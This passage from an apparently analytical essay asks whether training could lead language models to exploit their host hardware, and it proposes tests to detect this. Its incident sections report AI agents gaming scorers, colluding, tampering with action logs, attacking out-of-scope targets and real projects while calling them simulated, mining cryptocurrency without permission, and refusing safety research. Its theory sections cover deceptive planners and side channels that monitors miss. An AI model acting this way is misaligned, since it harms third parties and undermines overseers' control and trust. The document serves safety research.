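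The text does reduce the number of extra bits Model M needs. Without the text, a planner would have to work out what memory is and how hammering disturbs it, which might take thousands of bits, but a network trained on the text already has most of this information for other reasons. Identifying itself as one of 256 well-known language models would take only 8 more bits, and some training text may reward this. Much recent writing on the internet comes from language models, so a network that recognises its predecessors' style may predict that writing better.

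But a planner with those 8 bits can't use Model M unless it also knows how choosing geography over a repeated phrase would change accesses to particular rows of memory. That change depends on the compiler, the chip's layout, and where the software placed the weights on that run. Documents written years earlier can't contain all these details. A planner that knew it was a language model on a GPU, but not how its choices affect the GPU, would predict the same physical effects for every choice, so it would rank its options just as Model N does.

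So Occam's razor still seems to favour Model N for a system trained only on recorded text, though by a smaller margin than if the text never mentioned computers. Gradient training also doesn't follow Occam's razor perfectly. It has some bias toward simple solutions, but nobody can yet reliably measure that bias in bits. Researchers can measure how much information models have about themselves, but a correct answer to "What are you?" doesn't show that this information affects how the network compares its options.

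Planning over hardware also faces a practical obstacle that doesn't depend on simplicity. Even a planner with a perfect Model M would need an action that disturbed memory usefully and returned the benefit before the forward pass ended. Controlling another computer, for example, wouldn't improve the next-word prediction unless that computer's results reached the addresses the program was about to read.

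### Planners with goals beyond the next word

This reasoning assumes that the planner's goal is accurate prediction. Hubinger's deceptive planner has a different goal and predicts well only so that training won't change it before it can act. Preserving itself for later might greatly advance that goal, so the small gain available on each word wouldn't deter it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that this planner needs beliefs that a predictor has little reason to develop. It must believe that it is part of a program running on Earth, that its outputs during training influence its weights, and that its outputs after training affect the world. But a planner that arises because it helps with one prediction can treat the computation as its whole world, which ends when the prediction is made. It doesn't need a view about what it is, since existing planning algorithms choose actions without identifying themselves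 with any part of the world.

They also argue that training would gradually degrade the deceptive planner. While it behaves well, it only approves the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. That takes no intelligence, they say, so training should repurpose its weights for something more useful. They compare it to a network that learns to identify the subject of an image and the artist of a recording. If training continues on images alone, the network will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists.

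The comparison works if the weights are shared. Weights that the image task doesn't use would last until weight decay shrank them. Cohen and Hutter concede that this part of the argument depends on the network's architecture and isn't conclusive. A dormant planner could therefore persist for some time, but the gradient would not improve it, and it would still need a usable Model M before it could exploit the hardware.

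### Reading the answers through a leak

*Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, a post from 2023, describes a planner that training would favor. The post begins with aliens who train a captive human to predict alien text. After each wrong answer, they operate on the human's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. One careless instructor leaves a card with the answers where the human can see it. The human copies the card, perhaps adding an occasional mistake to avoid suspicion, and so escapes most of the surgery. The aliens believe they have trained a superb predictor, and discover their mistake when they put the human to work.

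The equivalent in a real network would be a planner that finds the correct next word through a software bug or side channel. It could then make the loss very small. Small losses tend to produce small weight updates, so training would largely stop changing the planner. The post argues that this requires only ordinary programming skill and the ability to find exploits, whereas steering the gradient mathematically might be impossibly hard. The planner would still need a broad understanding of how training works, and might have to find and use the bug or side channel within a single forward pass.

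Unlike the damaged photographs, this leak changes the loss, so the gradient may help the network learn to use it. Suppose a bug leaves the right answer, y, in a place that the network reads as an ordinary intermediate value, and the network outputs w × y. The squared-error loss is y²(w − 1)², and its slope with respect to w is 2y²(w − 1). Gradient descent therefore moves w towards 1, where the network copies the answer every time, without needing a planner.

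Now suppose the answer leaks only when another weight, b, is large enough to disturb memory. No formula in the program connects b to the leaked value, so the slope for b through this route is zero and training doesn't increase b. Gradient training can therefore learn to use a leak that is already there, but not to cause one. Causing one would take chance or a planner, and the planner would need something like Model M to know that a larger b would help.

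The leak would also protect the planner less than the post assumes. If a network raises the probability it gives the right word from 0.5 to 0.999, the gradient for that word's logit shrinks in size from 0.5 to 0.001. This makes the updates much smaller under plain gradient descent, but Adam rescales the gradients, so after a while the updates could be about as large as before. Weight decay also continues, and with a factor of 0.99997 per update, it would reduce a weight to about 5% of its value after 100,000 updates if the gradient didn't counteract it.

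The post ends with the question of how sure readers are that nanoGPT, a short program for training a small language model, contains no bugs. A commenter thought it looked fairly safe, because its network consists of simple operations on lists of numbers, and particular numbers would have to trigger a bug that gave access to memory outside the program. The commenter was more worried that someone would display the saved weights in a terminal program with a known flaw, which might treat some of them as commands. To exploit that flaw, the network would need precise control over hundreds of consecutive bytes of its own weights. Even 200 bytes is 1,600 bits, ten times the length of the 160-bit exploit that would essentially never arise by chance.

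The post's author replied that large training runs also send a model's outputs through complicated logging software, which an exploit could target without any control over the weights. This route is probably easier, but it depends on the outputs. Another commenter recalled work from about ten years earlier in which an automatic program repair system got perfect test results by deleting the tests. That system searched by trial and error and didn't need a planner.

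Others asked why a planner that could hack the computer would let training continue at all when it could fake the logs. The author answered that the planner might be able to read the answers but not to take over the whole machine undetected. Another objection was that developers may set problems whose answers nobody knows, so there would be no answers to leak. The author replied that the training program needs an answer to calculate a loss. This is true of prediction, but reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model does.

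### Predictors that learn to use tools

Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to imitation. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious danger, and say that regulators should treat them differently from imitators. Their reassurance therefore doesn't cover most of the systems that people now use. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents. Developers start with a base model that only predicts, then train it for reward while penalising it for moving too far from the base model's probabilities.

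The KL penalty doesn't turn the agent back into a predictor. It is usually a coefficient multiplied by the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Suppose the base model would choose an action one time in a million and the trained model always chooses it. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 13.8, so with a coefficient of 0.01 the penalty is 0.138. The action would still be worth taking if it earned 0.2 more reward than the alternatives.

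How the model learns to use tools also matters. If it trains by imitating recordings of someone else's sessions, its own computation can't change the recorded results, and Cohen and Hutter's first-occurrence argument still applies. If it trains with live tools, it issues a command, receives the result, and then chooses its next action. Its training then includes thousands of cases in which its outputs affect a real machine. Model N leaves out those effects and would predict the tool results badly, so training favours something closer to Model M.

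At first, this Model M would cover the effects of commands but not those of the network's own forward pass. A planner could know what running a program does to the computer without knowing what thinking about geography does to it. But the planner already represents itself as acting on a particular computer, which is part of why Model M takes so many resources, and in some set-ups it could learn the rest from experience. A commenter on *Gradient hacking via actual hacking* noted that reinforcement learning often runs many copies of a model on one machine, and argued that the copies could communicate through timing unless developers removed every timing cue.

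The GPU that both runs a model and times the model's programs is a simpler case. A model that can read the recorded times could learn that its programs run faster after it has reasoned briefly, when the chip is cooler. It could therefore observe the effect of its own forward passes repeatedly, even on hardware that works correctly. A planner that used this pattern to get better times would be planning over its own hardware, even if it represented the pattern only as "short reasoning, fast program", without representing heat.

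## Whether skills and self-knowledge carry over to exploits that training never rewarded

Gradient training does not favour an exploit that leaves the loss and the reward unchanged. The most serious objection to ruling out such exploits is that a model might still use skills that training rewarded on other tasks to exploit its own hardware. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to run commands, write programs and get around obstacles, and these models have a good deal of information about what they are.

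The argument that training selects neither for nor against exploits that never affect the loss doesn't answer this objection. If training can't select between two networks with the same loss, it also can't select between two networks that behave identically on every training task but differently afterwards. A network's behaviour in situations that training never included depends on how it generalises.

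Suppose a network's logit for using a loophole is −4 + uL + vR. L is 1 if the network detects a loophole, R is 1 if a score depends on the task, and u and v are weights that start at 0. In training, every loophole comes with a score, so L and R are always 1 together and each update changes u and v by the same amount. If using loopholes is rewarded, both weights rise. By the time each reaches 4, the logit has risen from −4 to 4, and the probability of using a loophole has risen from about 2% to about 98%. If the network then encounters a loophole when no score depends on the task, R is 0, the logit is −4 + 4 = 0, and the network uses the loophole half the time.

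In Sober's terms, training selected for using scored loopholes, and the use of unscored loopholes came along with it. A few training tasks that penalised using unscored loopholes would have lowered u and separated the two. Much also depends on what the network recognises as a loophole. If it has never connected weaknesses in memory chips with its general representation of a loophole, L is 0 when it encounters such a weakness, the logit stays at −4, and the habit doesn't carry over.

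To exploit its host machine in this way, a model would have to represent the fact that it is a program running on a machine. It would also need the skill to find exploits, and would have to use that skill unprompted for an end that training hadn't rewarded. A strategy of behaving well until training ended would also require it to distinguish training from deployment.

### What models know about the machine they run on

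*Taken out of context* (2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with the example of Brad Pitt waking up with extreme amnesia. He could know many facts about the actor Brad Pitt without acting on them, because he wouldn't know they were about him.

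*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explicitly includes hardware in its definition of situational awareness. A model with a high degree of it could use the fact that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware. The evidence that models had such awareness was mostly anecdotal at the time. When one user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address, it made up a program that called a language model much like itself. Early tests that asked models about their architecture and training were inconclusive.

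Later experiments showed clearer self-knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe their own tendencies, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being explicitly trained to do so. A model can therefore report facts about itself that its training text didn't contain. But a tendency to write insecure code is part of what the network computes, so other parts of the network can draw on it. They have no such access to which memory cells a computation disturbs, because the network doesn't compute that.

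The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has come closest to testing knowledge of hardware. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with almost no network access and prompted it to learn all it could about its deployment. The agent worked out the institute's name, the full name of the employee operating it, the cloud provider, and the specific hardware in use. AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of prompting, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

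However, the hardware it identified was probably not the hardware that ran the network. OpenClaw is a program that sends text to a language model and carries out the commands the model returns. In this experiment it reached the model through a proxy, so the network was presumably running on GPUs somewhere else. An agent in this position can fully inventory the computer that executes its commands without learning anything about the hardware that runs the network.

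None of these results shows that a model knows which chip it runs on, and that knowledge would be only a small part of what it would need to plan over its hardware. It would also need something like Model M, which predicts how each choice of computation changes the physical machine.

### Telling tests from real use

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* lists more evidence, from earlier work, that models can recognise tests. During an information retrieval task, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it might be in a test. Other researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It correctly identified them as alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose.

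The ability to recognise tests seems to grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a power-law relationship between the two in the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the measured ability by the same factor, so larger models should recognise tests better, at least until the measure reaches its ceiling.

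*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to look for a distinction between evaluation and deployment prompts inside six models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, with weights chosen to make the sum high for one kind of prompt and low for another. In all six models, the probe at the best layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen evaluation prompt a higher value than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

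An AUROC of 0.7 would do little to help a model misbehave only outside tests. Suppose the probe's values for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, and the model mistakes 1% of tests for real use. It would then recognise only about 6% of real uses, and it would misbehave in about ten of every 1,000 tests. With an AUROC of 0.95 and the same error rate, it would recognise about half of real uses. The six models may distinguish tests from real use better than the 0.7 figure suggests, since it is only a minimum and a model can combine many clues over a long session.

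On the other hand, a probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may never use the weighted sum the researchers found. Test questions also tend to be tidier than what people type into a chatbot, so a probe might separate the two by style without the network representing the concept of a test. Asking the model directly avoids this problem. In November 2025 AISI found that models could reliably distinguish alignment evaluations from harmless deployment data when prompted to, but this doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

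These results all compare tests with real use, and none measures whether a model can tell that its weights are about to change. A reinforcement learning task looks much like a test because both have a scorer, so a model that recognises tests would probably recognise the task as a test too. But it might not know whether the result would be used to train it.

The ability to recognise tests may matter less for hardware exploits than for other kinds of misbehaviour. People who read a model's answers can catch it lying or cheating. But if nobody monitors the memory cells, a model could disturb them in training, in tests and in use without needing to hide it.

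### Skill at finding exploits

The evidence for skill is strong, at least in software. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic defences and no planted route for an attacker. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, but didn't tell them how. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks.

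The network was easier to attack than many real ones. No human or AI defender responded to the intrusion, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

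Even so, a model that can do this can probably read a paper about a hardware flaw and write a program that exploits it. Exploiting the flaw with its own forward pass would be much harder, for two reasons.

One reason these skills may not carry over is the lack of feedback. The models in Zero Energy succeeded by experimenting for many hours, trying something, reading what came back and trying something else. A forward pass that disturbs another user's photographs returns nothing that the model can read. The model could experiment only if the effect appeared in something it reads, such as the recorded running times of its programs.

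The other reason is that understanding a process doesn't give control over it. A cardiologist can explain how the heart keeps its rhythm, but she can't stop her own heart by thinking about it. *GPUHammer* used code written to activate chosen memory rows, whereas a language model chooses words. The model may have some influence over what it thinks about as it chooses them, but there is no evidence that it can arrange its own multiplications to hammer a chosen row of memory.

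An agent skilled with software also has less reason to try a hardware exploit, because running commands is a far easier way to get what it wants from a computer than disturbing memory with its own forward pass. If developers closed most of the software routes, a capable agent might have more reason to consider hardware, but it would still lack the feedback and control that such an exploit requires.

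### What agents have done without being asked

In several tests and incidents in 2026, agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before its release, in a simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on, against software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI changed the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

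Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since OpenAI used its own evaluations, and AISI tested the model on cyber tasks without the safeguards meant to block such attacks. The two results show that good or bad behaviour in one set of tests may not carry over to another.

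A simulation also leaves some doubt about what the model thought it was doing, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. An earlier incident involved the real internet. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That leaves one such run among the other models' 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real software project, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

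Anthropic then replayed that run from a particular point in its transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. All four models started from the same point, so the large difference must come mostly from the models, and therefore from how their developers trained them. The replays can't show which part of the training was responsible.

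Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model in simulated copies of the original test and examined its reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

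In these results, the idea of a test appeared in the model's reasoning as an excuse for behaving badly. This is the reverse of the common worry that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour of this kind as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Other tests found much less unasked misbehaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two Claude models frequently refused to help with some of the research. After four earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review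 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In those four, the model had been told, incorrectly, that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

Serious attacks that nobody asked for therefore seem to occur mostly in hacking tests, where the model has already been told to attack computers and only has to go beyond the permitted targets. That is a smaller step than going from an ordinary task, such as predicting a word, to exploiting the physical memory the program runs on.

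### Whether training had rewarded the same ends

An action that nobody requested may still serve a goal that training rewarded. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had attempted it, often without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules or going out of scope to reach a goal by a shortcut, so the models were still pursuing the goal their task had set.

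The best evidence about motives comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark to test how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

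The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of scope. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that they also had a general inclination to help their "peers". Their main goal was thus a passing score, which is what developers reward when they train agents on tasks with automatic scorers, however the agent gets it. So the attack is strong evidence that agents will use methods nobody asked for, but weak evidence that they will pursue goals that training didn't reward.

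The agents also misunderstood the scorer. They had found a way to produce the answers it required, but they thought it would check how they had obtained them, and they spent much of their effort trying to get past a check that OpenAI hadn't set up. This looks more like planning based on a mistaken model of the scorer than simple repetition of actions that had earned a reward before. Such planning could, in principle, arrive at an exploit that training never rewarded.

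Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is the incident's best candidate for a goal that training hadn't rewarded, since an agent gains no score by helping another pass. But many of these agents had little budget left or believed they had already ruined their own chances. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, the agents may have carried a rewarded habit of cooperation into a setting where nobody wanted it, much as the weight u carried over in the loophole example.

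Training might have rewarded the forbidden behaviour directly. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If using them ever helped an agent pass a task, policy gradients would have made the behaviour more common. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, but The Decoder reports that METR's wider proposals for investigating such incidents include checking whether specific reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

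An observation by METR suggests that agents' habits may closely follow what scorers have looked at in the past. At least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed small-scale tests of a way to do so. Yet they seemed uninterested in altering their recorded reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and METR thinks the agents may have learned from this not to worry about scorers reading it, but it is unsure and mentions other explanations. If METR is right, agents learn to attend only to what has affected their scores, so they would ignore a physical side effect that never has.

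METR's conclusions are also less certain than its figures make them look. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to analyse most of this material. Those agents sometimes made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying.

### Exploiting the host machine itself

The closest reported case to unprompted hardware exploitation involves ROME, an experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, no prompt had triggered the mining, and ROME's assigned task didn't require it. The researchers suggested that agents can spontaneously develop such unauthorised behaviour during reinforcement learning.

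Mining takes a lot of computing power, so ROME used hardware for a purpose that had no obvious connection with its task. This makes it better evidence of an unrewarded purpose than the Hugging Face attack, although we would need the reward records to show that mining never coincided with a higher reward. But ROME mined by using tools and running code, and the processors worked as designed. The extra heat and electricity use came from the mining program, not from the forward passes that launched it.

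As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a model exploiting a physical side effect of its own host machine unprompted. Human researchers carried out the GPU memory attacks described so far. In the incidents with AI agents, the agents all acted through software, often with tools they had permission to use.

Nobody has documented a case, but this is only modest evidence against one, because the investigations of 2026 weren't designed to find it. Anthropic scanned for web and internet addresses, and METR studied transcripts and messages. A forward pass that disturbed a neighbouring row of memory would leave no trace in any of these, and anyone whose files it corrupted would probably blame a faulty chip.

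The incidents add to the concern about using one GPU both to run a model and to time the programs it writes. A model that can read the recorded times gets feedback on a hardware side effect, and training may already have taught it to look for ways around the timer. Neither AISI's tests nor the Hugging Face attack gave an agent that kind of feedback.

Models can also affect their hardware by writing the software that runs them. If the successor is a dense network, an agent that writes the successor's software would have far more control over the memory than the successor's weights do. The exploit would be in the code, which engineers can at least read before running it.

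## How to test whether training selected for a side effect

Suppose an engineer finds that a trained model flips more bits in nearby memory than she expected. To learn whether training selected for this, she has to find out whether the flips themselves influenced the weights. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for hardware, so the procedure here is a proposal. She compares the effect with a baseline, cuts the link between the effect and its consequence, and then moves the model to different hardware. Cryptographic engineers already routinely use the leakage test in the baseline comparison, and Krueger and colleagues ran experiments much like the link-cutting step in simulated environments.

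### Comparing the effect with a baseline

To find out whether the effect is related to training, the engineer can first run the same program on the same chip with the trained weights, with the random weights from which training started, and with weights from runs that used different random seeds. To count bit flips, she fills the memory around the network with a known pattern, runs the network, and checks which bits changed.

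If the untrained networks flip as many bits as the trained ones, the flips come from the program or the chip. If only one of many trained networks flips bits, chance is the most likely explanation. If nearly all the trained networks flip bits and the untrained ones don't, training regularly produces the flips, but they could still be a by-product of something else that training selected for.

Power draw and radio emission are harder to compare because they vary from one measurement to the next. Cryptographic engineers face the same problem when they check whether a chip's power draw depends on its secret key. Their usual method compares the averages of two sets of measurements with Welch's t-test,

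t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average of each set, s² its variance and n the number of measurements. The bottom line is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. Engineers usually report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. According to Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, chance produces a value that extreme about seven times in a million.

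Suppose the trained network draws 300.1 watts on average and the untrained one 300.0, and single measurements of each have a standard deviation of 2 watts. With 10,000 measurements of each network, t is about 3.5. With 20,000, t is 5 and the engineer reports a leak. The difference is 0.1 watts in both cases, so crossing the threshold doesn't mean the effect is large. *Rosita* (2019), a paper on removing such leaks from encryption software, warns that a positive result reveals little about whether an attacker could exploit the leak. A positive result reveals even less about why training produced the leak.

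The comparison also has to be fair. *SPARC* (2026) describes tests on simulated processors in which the two groups of measurements differ only in the secret key. For a neural network, the engineer would change only the weights, keep the inputs and the chip the same, and alternate between the networks so that temperature changes affect both equally. She also needs several training runs, because a million measurements of one trained network can prove that it differs from another but are still evidence about a single run.

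The test can produce false positives and false negatives. According to *Rosita++* (2021), the threshold of 4.5 assumes a single comparison, but engineers often compare power draw at every moment of a computation. With a million moments, chance alone should produce about seven false positives. A negative result applies only to the inputs and number of measurements used. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) used 1.5 million measurements for each group on a single microcontroller.

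The t-test can also miss a difference that leaves the average unchanged. If one network draws a steady 300 watts and another alternates evenly between 250 and 350, both average 300. Mikulec and colleagues propose the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of measurements. They tried it on a small network that performed its multiplications in random order to hide its weights. The test detected leaks that the t-test had missed, and they used the moments it flagged to recover one byte of a weight.

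### Cutting the link

If training regularly produces the effect, the engineer can test whether its consequence matters by removing that consequence. She sets up 40 training runs with different seeds and randomly assigns them to two groups. In the linked group, the network's activity flips bits as usual. In the cut group, software restores the disturbed memory before anything reads it. Restoring memory takes time, so the linked group should copy the same amount of data somewhere harmless. After training, she runs all 40 networks on the same flawed machine and counts how many in each group flip bits.

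Suppose 12 of the 20 linked networks do so and 3 of the 20 cut ones. If the link made no difference, chance would put 12 or more of the 15 affected networks in the linked group about 0.4% of the time. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008. The engineer would have good evidence that the flips influenced training.

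Equal rates would suggest a by-product, but 20 runs per group can rule out only strong selection. If the counts were 8 in the linked group and 7 in the cut group, the true rate could plausibly be from 25 percentage points higher in the cut group to 35 points higher in the linked group.

Krueger and colleagues note that too little capacity, too little training, or bad luck can keep a learner from pursuing an advantage that training could reward. They therefore made their environments simple enough to be confident that a learner would pursue any such advantage. With a real network, the engineer could add runs that deliberately reward the bit flips. If flipping doesn't become more common even in those runs, the experiment was too weak to detect selection.

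The groups might also differ because random corruption changed the course of training in a way that happened to produce more networks that flip bits. To check this, the engineer can add a group in which each run receives the flips that another run caused. These networks receive as much corruption as the linked ones, but it doesn't depend on their own weights. If they flip bits as often as the linked networks, the corruption merely disturbed training, but if they do so less often, training responded to the connection between a network and its own flips. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy when they moved learners between copies of an environment.

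### Finding the route

If the connection matters, the consequence must have fed back through the loss or reward, an outer loop, the network's own planning, or some combination of these.

An outer loop is the easiest cause to check. The engineer repeats the experiment without choosing among runs or checkpoints, or chooses at random. If the difference disappears, the choosing caused it. Krueger and colleagues made this comparison in their news recommender, running 20 trials and using the same random seeds with and without population-based training. To find out why the outer loop had its effect, they also replaced population-based training in the prisoner's dilemma with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over a set number of moves. Learners then cooperated only if that total covered more than one move, which suggests that a longer time horizon can be enough to cause the problem.

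If the difference persists without an outer loop, the engineer should check whether the side effect is influencing the loss. She can save the weights before some of the updates, repeat those updates on a machine without the flaw, and compare the losses and gradients. She should also rebuild each batch from the original data, because a bit flip may have corrupted the stored copy. In reinforcement learning, she also has to check the reward.

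To test for planning, a researcher can freeze the weights and give the model tasks that show it the results of its actions, with the link between actions and results intact in some runs and cut in others. The weights can't change, so if the model's behaviour differs consistently between the two conditions, the network is responding to something in its input.

This test follows from a definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which describes agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say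 the same of most policies that reinforcement learning produces, which don't adapt while frozen but would be different after retraining. If the model in the experiment adapts only after retraining, then training is responding to the consequence. If it adapts while frozen, the network itself is responding, though it may be following a simple learned habit rather than an elaborate plan.

A model that had read about memory flaws might plan to exploit them without ever seeing whether it succeeded. The link-cutting experiment wouldn't detect this planning, because the model would try the exploit equally often in both groups. The engineer would correctly conclude that training hadn't selected for the exploit, but she would be wrong to treat it as a harmless by-product.

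### Moving the model to different hardware

Moving the frozen model to a different kind of chip can help detect such a planner. The engineer should record both the model's memory access pattern and the bit flips, since either can change without the other.

If the model makes the same memory accesses on the new chip but the bit flips stop, the new memory is probably less fragile, and the engineer has learned little about selection. If the accesses and flips both continue on several chips with different memory layouts, the flips are likely a crude by-product of something like heavy memory use, because an exploit fitted to one layout should fail on another. If the model changes its accesses and flips bits by a new route, planning is the most plausible explanation, since training couldn't have fitted the weights to a chip they had never run on. The model would need some information about the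 new chip to do this, so the engineer should include an accurate description of the chip in some tests and a false one in others.

If the behaviour itself vanishes when the model is moved to a different GPU, the cause may be rounding. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, show that a trained model computes slightly different functions on different GPUs. In their simplest example, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 gives about 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen image got one label on one GPU and a different label on another. This worked in roughly 94% or more of attempts for every pair of GPUs except one, on which one of the classifiers gave bit-identical results. An engineer should therefore move some ordinary models between the same GPUs and check how often their behaviour changes.

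How Möller and colleagues built these classifiers is also evidence about what gradients can do. They couldn't use gradient descent to enlarge the rounding differences, which have no usable derivative, so they used it only to bring the image close to the boundary between two labels. Then they searched on real machines, trying up to 256 altered copies of the network in each round, with reordered weights or a few flipped bits, until one copy gave different labels on the two GPUs.

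### Preventing information from getting in

Engineers could try to prevent the feedback altogether. In *Side-channels*, David Dalrymple argues that deterministic execution can stop information from leaking into a computation, though he accepts that it is hard to stop information from leaking out. An attacker inside a computation can only work with the values being computed. If the computation is deterministic and the machine performs it correctly, those values depend only on the inputs. They would be the same on any other correct machine, so they can't reveal anything about the one running the computation.

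In *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, the commenter β-redex objected that information can also leak inwards, and gave Spectre as an example. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. When a processor guesses wrong, it discards the results, but traces of that work remain in its cache. A malicious program can use those traces to read data it has no permission to see, even from inside a sandbox.

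Dalrymple replied that such a program must detect the traces, and that it does so with clocks, timers, shared memory or messages between processes, all of which can vary between runs. He was confident that the attack would be impossible without them. A later comment in the thread called this somewhat circular, because it assumes that engineers can find and remove every source of nondeterminism. Rowhammer itself might serve as a crude clock if a program could judge how long an instruction took by counting the rounds of hammering needed to flip a bit.

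In *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (2010), Aviram, Hu and colleagues explain that removing the official clocks doesn't stop a program from measuring time on a parallel machine, because it can run one thread in a loop and use the loop count as a clock. Their solution was an operating system in which parallel processes share no memory while running and exchange results only at fixed points, so the count no longer depends on how fast the threads run. For tasks that rarely needed to exchange data, their prototype was about as efficient as ordinary systems.

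Another commenter pointed out that errors would still get through. Dalrymple cited a study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. He estimated that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours, which at that rate would produce at most about 0.06 faults. That rate now looks too low for large GPU runs. Meta's report on Llama 3 covers 54 days of training, or about 21 million GPU-hours, during which silent data corruption caused six interruptions. That is about 290 per billion GPU-hours. But Dalrymple also argued that random faults carry no useful information about the outside world, which holds at the higher rate too, though it doesn't cover faults that the computation itself causes.

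Deterministic execution would stop a side effect from reaching the loss through the machine, as long as the machine works correctly. It wouldn't protect the photographs, because damage to them happens outside the machine. It also wouldn't prevent an outer loop from choosing the coolest-running model. And a developer who rewards a model for writing fast programs can't meet Dalrymple's conditions, because the reward is a clock reading.

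### How practical bit-exact execution is

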